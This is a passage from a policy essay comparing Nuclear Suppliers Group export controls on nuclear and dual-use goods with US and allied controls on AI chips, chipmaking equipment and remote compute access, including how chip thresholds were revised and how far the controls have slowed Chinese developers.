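The NSG's catch-all clause is looser than the European rule. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Are there provisions to control items that are not listed*, members should require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. European law lists knowledge, suspicion and official notice as triggers, while the NSG leaves each member to apply its own version. The clause also mentions only explosive activity, whereas the rule for listed goods also covers nuclear plants outside safeguards. To apply the clause to a secret enrichment plant, an official would have to argue that the plant is connected with a bomb.

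Such vague duties burden exporters. A company that sells valves to thousands of customers cannot easily tell which of them to suspect. It may turn away harmless business out of caution, or it can be careless and say that it noticed nothing. Heathcote warned in the same speech that controlling too many goods and suppliers strains the licensing and enforcement agencies, so that they miss individual exports.

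Enforcement also differs between countries. Thorne observed in 1997 that many states already had catch-all controls but might not mean the same thing by them. The 2004 clause did little to change this, since members follow their own licensing practices and nobody checks how they apply the guidelines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group only encourages them to share information about catch-all refusals, so a buyer refused unlisted valves in one member state may succeed in another.

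### India and Pakistan

Thorne's statement to the 1997 seminar that no member had broken its commitments was generous. Stewart cites British files that record concern about Russia supplying India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant in 1994.

From the late 1990s to 2007, according to Reitmann, Russia used both Warsaw exceptions to justify exports of nuclear fuel and equipment to India. Other members replied that the earlier agreement was only a framework for cooperation, with no concrete promise of supply, and that Russia had not shown that reactor safety was at risk. In 2004 China used the exception for existing agreements to justify supplying reactors to Pakistan, and members again objected that the document it cited was not a supply agreement. If Reitmann describes the documents correctly, the objectors had the better case in both disputes. But each supplier interprets the guidelines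 for itself, and the group has no penalties for violating them.

In 2008 the members changed the rule for India by consensus, at the request of the United States. The policy, which the IAEA published and the group's history summarises, lets members export trigger-list and dual-use goods to India for peaceful use in safeguarded civilian plants. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants and open the civilian ones to inspection. It also promised to sign an Additional Protocol, follow the NSG guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

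This returned India to something close to the older arrangement, in which inspectors watch the imported reactor but stay out of the plant next door, except that nobody is hiding the second plant. Imported fuel can also free India's own uranium for weapons if India chooses to use it that way. Reitmann also reports the criticism that nuclear material still passes between the civilian and military sides.

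The 2008 exception for India weakened the Warsaw condition more than the Russian and Chinese sales did, because every member agreed to it, whereas Russia and China had at least claimed to be following the rule. After 2008, a state with enough diplomatic support could stay outside the NPT, keep its nuclear weapons and still buy reactors from the group's members. Pakistan has no such exemption. The safeguards on the exported goods themselves have held up better, since the reactors Russia and China supplied are under IAEA inspection.

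### The group in 2026

India and Pakistan have both applied to join the group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the group has turned them down because they are not members of the NPT, but NPT membership is a factor the group considers, not a strict requirement. The group's criteria also mention regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaties as alternatives to the NPT. Brazil became a member on that basis in April 1996, before it joined the NPT. Unlike India and Pakistan, however, Brazil had placed all its nuclear activities under safeguards.

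Reitmann gives other reasons for the deadlock over India. Opponents say India already follows the guidelines, so its membership would add little, and that another member would make consensus harder to reach. Pakistan faces similar objections and criticism of its proliferation record. In 1997, Thorne doubted that a group of more than 40 members could work efficiently, and the NSG now has 48.

The technical work continues despite these disputes. A three-year review of both lists ended in 2013 with 54 amendments. According to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), the members endorsed a review in 2024 that found no need to change the special arrangements for enrichment technology. The next year they revised the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand and can be used to make heavy water. The new entry has a lower temperature range, to match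 actual operating conditions, and also covers machines that work with helium.

The group announces such changes every year, and the IAEA publishes them together every three years, most recently on 21 April 2026. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's slides for the 2026 NPT review conference, each government may update its national list either when the group announces a change or when the IAEA publishes it. A change that members agreed in 2023 could therefore have taken until 2026 to reach some national lists.

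The decline in information sharing is more serious. Reitmann writes that members now share less because relations between several of them have worsened, and governments are reluctant to give sensitive information to rivals. Refusal notices work only if the next supplier sees them, so a member with an up-to-date control list can still sell to a buyer that another member has good reason to distrust.

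### The recipients' objection

Developing countries have long complained that the suppliers restrict a trade the NPT promised them. Article IV of the treaty protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for cooperation in it. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, M. S. Ayatollahi, made this complaint at the 1997 seminar, adding that his remarks were not necessarily his government's formal position. He said that countries that had joined the NPT and accepted full inspection still depended on an informal group they did not belong to for their development. He argued that meeting the technical conditions gave a buyer no security if suppliers refused licences for political reasons. He thought the new Additional Protocol left suppliers no excuse for refusing legitimate requests.

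Ayatollahi also challenged the group's chart showing that members had approved almost all licence applications between 1993 and 1996. He replied that most of the licensed trade was between members, noting that 415 of the world's 442 power reactors stood in member states. From this he concluded that more than 95 per cent of trade in reactor fuel and equipment took place inside the group. The reactor figures give about 94 per cent, and a count of reactors is only a rough guide to trade. His main point still stands, because a high overall approval rate is weak evidence of how outsiders fare.

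Heathcote answered that Britain received about 200 applications a year for goods on the NSG lists and refused around ten, of which only one or two concerned members of the NPT. Britain approved more dual-use exports for ordinary industry than it refused, even for countries that had neither joined the NPT nor accepted full-scope safeguards. He added that British industry was keen to export nuclear goods and technology to fast-growing economies such as China, because Europe was building almost no new nuclear power stations.

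These figures are more useful than the group's chart because they give some information about who was refused. But they cover one country and omit buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. Heathcote justified the few refusals to treaty members by pointing to Iraq, which had made the same promises as the other members. Revelations after 2002 that Iran had been secretly working on centrifuges in 1997 strengthened his argument. But it doesn't answer the complaint of a country that has nothing to hide and can appeal a refusal only to the supplier's own government.

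The NPT's members have not settled the matter. In 2010 they encouraged states to use internationally agreed guidelines in their export controls. At the 2022 review conference, a committee chair's text, reprinted by the NPT Briefing Book, called for controls on dual-use exports and an end to "undue constraints" on peaceful trade. However, the conference adopted no final document.

### What can be measured

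Reitmann reports that in 2022 export controls covered about 2 per cent of the European Union's exports, and that refusals came to 0.04 per cent. Those figures cover all dual-use goods that the EU controls, not only the nuclear-related ones. They suggest that the controls place little burden on trade as a whole, but they don't show whether the controls stop weapons programmes. A low refusal rate might mean that buyers are honest, officials are lenient, or suspect buyers have gone elsewhere.

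The effectiveness of export controls is hard to measure, as Thorne accepted, because nobody can count the purchases that buyers never attempted or the diversions that nobody discovered. He said that controls cannot prevent proliferation by themselves, but can delay it while diplomacy works and push a buyer towards a worse and often more expensive option. Iraq's choice of electromagnetic separation fits the last point, though it came before the 1992 rules.

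The full-scope condition is somewhat easier to judge, because the states it affected are few and well known. Brazil is the encouraging case. Carmen Moura, a Brazilian diplomat, told the 1997 seminar that her country had given up self-sufficiency because it wanted modern technology, and that its new policy put it in a much better position to negotiate access to sensitive technologies. But she also credited the return of democracy and the reconciliation with Argentina. The two countries had already agreed in July 1991, before the Warsaw meeting, to set up a joint inspection agency, so the condition may have reinforced their decision but did not cause it.

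India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, six years after the suppliers adopted the full-scope safeguards condition in Warsaw, and it never accepted safeguards on all its nuclear plants. The condition evidently put India at some disadvantage, since it opened its civilian plants to inspection in exchange for an exemption.

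## How far does this precedent carry over to AI chips and chipmaking equipment?

The suppliers nearly put computers on the dual-use list. Weapon designers use fast computers to simulate how a bomb implodes, and the draft list the working group discussed at Annapolis in October 1991 included them. Britain proposed dealing with them in a separate forum for certain types of computers, and other delegations supported the idea. The list the members published in 1992 has no entry for computers.

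Supercomputers already had their own export controls. The United States and Japan, which made most of them, had coordinated their export rules since the 1980s, and Britain may have had that arrangement in mind. American licences could require a foreign buyer to keep usage logs and limit who had access to the machine. The control threshold was 195 million theoretical operations a second in 1991, and the two governments had raised it to 1,500 million by 1994. Home computers passed the original threshold before the end of the 1990s, whereas a lathe accurate to 0.006 mm is still a good one today.

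### Chips as uranium, chips as lathes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They name the NSG as one of the bodies that coordinate controls on nuclear material. They argue that advanced chips and enriched uranium are both hard to make, that the amount of computing largely determines what an AI system can do, and that officials can count chips because they are physical objects. Under their proposal, a seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the records put them. They want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and they hope China would help, as Moscow and Washington once cooperated on fissile material.

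Uranium is an awkward comparison for AI chips, however, because it is on the trigger list and inspectors account for it after the sale. An AI chip is more like a lathe. Both have many harmless buyers, and the supplier has to judge each buyer individually. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe officials measuring quantities before and after transit, which is how nuclear material is accounted for. The 1992 rules for dual-use goods include no such accounting.

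In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) draws mainly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Belfield mentions the NSG in a footnote as one of several similar arrangements, and in the main text compares its dual-use list with the AI chip supply chain. Each item on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, located in the United States and a few friendly countries. The best AI chips also make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so controls on them would not affect most of the electronics trade.

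The figures on concentration are good evidence that suppliers could agree, but weaker evidence that buyers would go along. Belfield concedes that an agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic production and divide states into haves and have-nots, as the NPT does, and that it might antagonise China further. The reply is that today's export controls already create the same incentives, and that most assessments in 2024 found smuggling to be small.

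Ansari (2026) raises a more damaging objection in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which examines whether the proposed technical checks can be built. Export controls on chips depend on someone being able to verify how a buyer uses them, detect diversion through third countries and stop a barred company from renting the same computing power. Ansari finds that the controls themselves provide none of this. The same is true of the dual-use guidelines, but the IAEA at least inspects the buyer's declared nuclear plants, while no agency inspects data centres.

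### How a chip slips under a threshold

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both thresholds and needed a licence.

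Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It still scored 4,992, but it no longer met the second test, so it needed no licence. The slower links made it slightly less useful to developers who join thousands of chips for one training run.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the rule. It dropped the test of link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule. To stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a large one, it also covered chips that scored 1,600 or more if they had a density of at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. A lower tier covered less dense chips if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2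 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 148 × 16 = 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, so it fell just short of both lower-tier tests. The US government extended the licence requirement to the H20 in April 2025.

A buyer of milling machines could also choose a model just outside the limits of the 1992 list, but only from those already on sale. China, by contrast, was a big enough market for Nvidia to design chips that fell just outside the export limits. However, one government could rewrite its chip rule in a year, whereas any change to the NSG's list needs the consent of all 48 members.

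Better training methods will also make any fixed limit on computing obsolete, according to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They suggest that experts regularly revise the limit based on how little computing a new model needs to match an older one's results. The nuclear lists are easier to maintain because the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs does not halve every few months, as the computing needed for a given level of AI performance does.

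### The American rules in December 2026

The current rules tighten some controls and relax others. Sending advanced AI chips to China, or to other countries under an American arms embargo, requires a licence. The bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a licence is also required to sell them to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, even if the company is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips abroad without licences, and that officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

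The relaxation came in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse certain exports from the United States to China. Officials now judge an application case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and moves data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a score of about 15,800, qualifies. The 21,000 limit is more than four times the score at which a chip needed a licence under the 2022 rules. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

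The most recent change took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are made. The rule also restricts foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and this is the closest it comes to a catch-all control.

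### Renting instead of buying

A centrifuge enriches uranium only where it is installed, so an exporter can learn a good deal about how it will be used from its destination. But a company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing anything. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or the other restricted countries.

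Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million points on the same scale, in one data centre or across several linked ones. About 760 H200s reach it. In ninety days at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, around a tenth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The limit is therefore low by the standards of large developers. A customer might still stay below the limit by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

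Like the European catch-all clause, the rule depends on what the exporter knows, but it covers listed chips going to places where they could otherwise be exported without a licence. It also applies to use after the sale, whereas under the dual-use guidelines a supplier has only the buyer's promise about later use. If a data centre begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold a year after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that owner or operator took no part in the purchase.

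### Refusals and conditions of supply

The chip rules have no counterpart to the NSG's denial notifications. They have less need for one because the United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with its technology. A US refusal can therefore bind a factory in Taiwan, whereas a refusal by one NSG member binds only that member. But the lack of notifications still leaves a gap among companies that rent out computing. As Ansari notes, a customer refused by one provider can split the work among others, which have no way of knowing about the refusal. A system of shared notices would probably have to include these companies, which compete with one another, as well as governments.

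Conditions of supply for AI chips are patchy. According to *Export License Exception Expanded*, an American scheme let data centres in certain countries meet security requirements in advance and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, would have built on this scheme within a worldwide licensing system. The bureau never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

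Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to detect diversion. Legislators may attach it to the annual defence bill. One method is to check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 200 kilometres from the server that sent the challenge. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but did not put this in writing.

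These checks would do only a small part of what safeguards do. They could show that a chip was in Johor rather than Shenzhen, but not who was using it or for what. Inspections of data centres would come closer to safeguards. The bill allows them as an alternative, but Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text requires only "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Iraq trucked its separation equipment away while inspectors were in the country.

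To learn what a chip has computed, inspectors would need meters on the chip itself or some cryptographic proof of the training run. Ansari classes these among the least developed methods. The meters would take from 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use. The equivalent of full-scope safeguards would be to inspect every large data centre in a country, including those that use domestically made chips. The present rules don't require this, though Belfield's agreement could in principle.

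### The machines that make the chips

Controls on chipmaking equipment are the closest match to the NSG, since several exporting states apply similar rules through their own laws. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Netherlands has kept them from China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own equipment makers, then pressed its allies to do the same. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for some of ASML's less advanced machines that September. Neither government named China in its rules, just as the NSG has no list of forbidden countries.

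The precedent fits extreme ultraviolet lithography machines well. They have one maker and one purpose, so they resemble the "especially designed" equipment on the trigger list more than they resemble a lathe. Britain had a harder time controlling inverter exports to Pakistan in 1978 because several countries made inverters. The precedent fits less well for the pumps, valves and chemicals that a chip factory also needs.

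But the three governments reached agreement differently. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to its controls. It also claimed the right to require licenses for some equipment made abroad if the maker used American technology. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls, and the exemption gave them a reason to keep those controls. NSG members have no similar way to put pressure on one another. Because one power leads this arrangement and directs it against a rival, it is closer to CoCom than to the NSG.

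### A buyer that makes its own

Iraq had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the 1992 rules helped suppliers hold it to that promise by refusing to sell it equipment such as machine tools. China has made no comparable promise about AI. It therefore has little reason to see American controls as anything other than an attempt to hold it back, and the November rule openly refers to stopping companies in "countries of concern" from training advanced models. Hendrycks and his co-authors want China to join the arrangement and track its own chips to keep them from terrorists. That would be much more like the NSG, which has included Moscow from the start, but China seems unlikely to join while it remains the main target.

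A government that refuses sales of AI chips also gives up far more money than one that refuses sales of a few lathes. Albright put the cost of Iraq's whole enrichment effort at more than $1 billion. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

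Much of the refusal now comes from China, whereas Iraq never turned away a willing supplier, even though it learned to make many of its own components. Washington had approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Chinese-made chips already dominated the Chinese market.

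### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws one to two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. This is only one firm's estimate, but even half as many chips would make the 2024 view that smuggling was insignificant look out of date.

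The same smuggling suggests that the controls hurt Chinese buyers, who would have little reason to pay smugglers for chips they could easily get at home. The firm also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in the weeks after the November rule, so Chinese demand for computing abroad appears to have been large. It expects Chinese developers to do more of their training at home. How much that slows them depends on how good Chinese chips are and how many the factories can make, and therefore on the equipment controls.

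How far the precedent carries over also depends on how far better methods can replace chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's present model in about fifteen months, assuming that both have the same methods. The rival would also have improved by then, so the developer would remain about fifteen months behind. If a country's first bomb would take two years to make, having only a tenth of the centrifuges would delay it by much longer than that.

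Belfield's proposals assume that growth in computing will continue to drive much of AI's progress, and would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms made that growth less important. Chips would still matter in that case, because developers need them to test new methods as well as to train the final model. A chip shortage can therefore slow the discovery of methods that would compensate for it.

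Chinese developers can avoid part of that cost by using what others publish. The controls have probably slowed them by months rather than years. They have probably limited the number of experiments developers can run and customers they can serve more than they have affected any single model.
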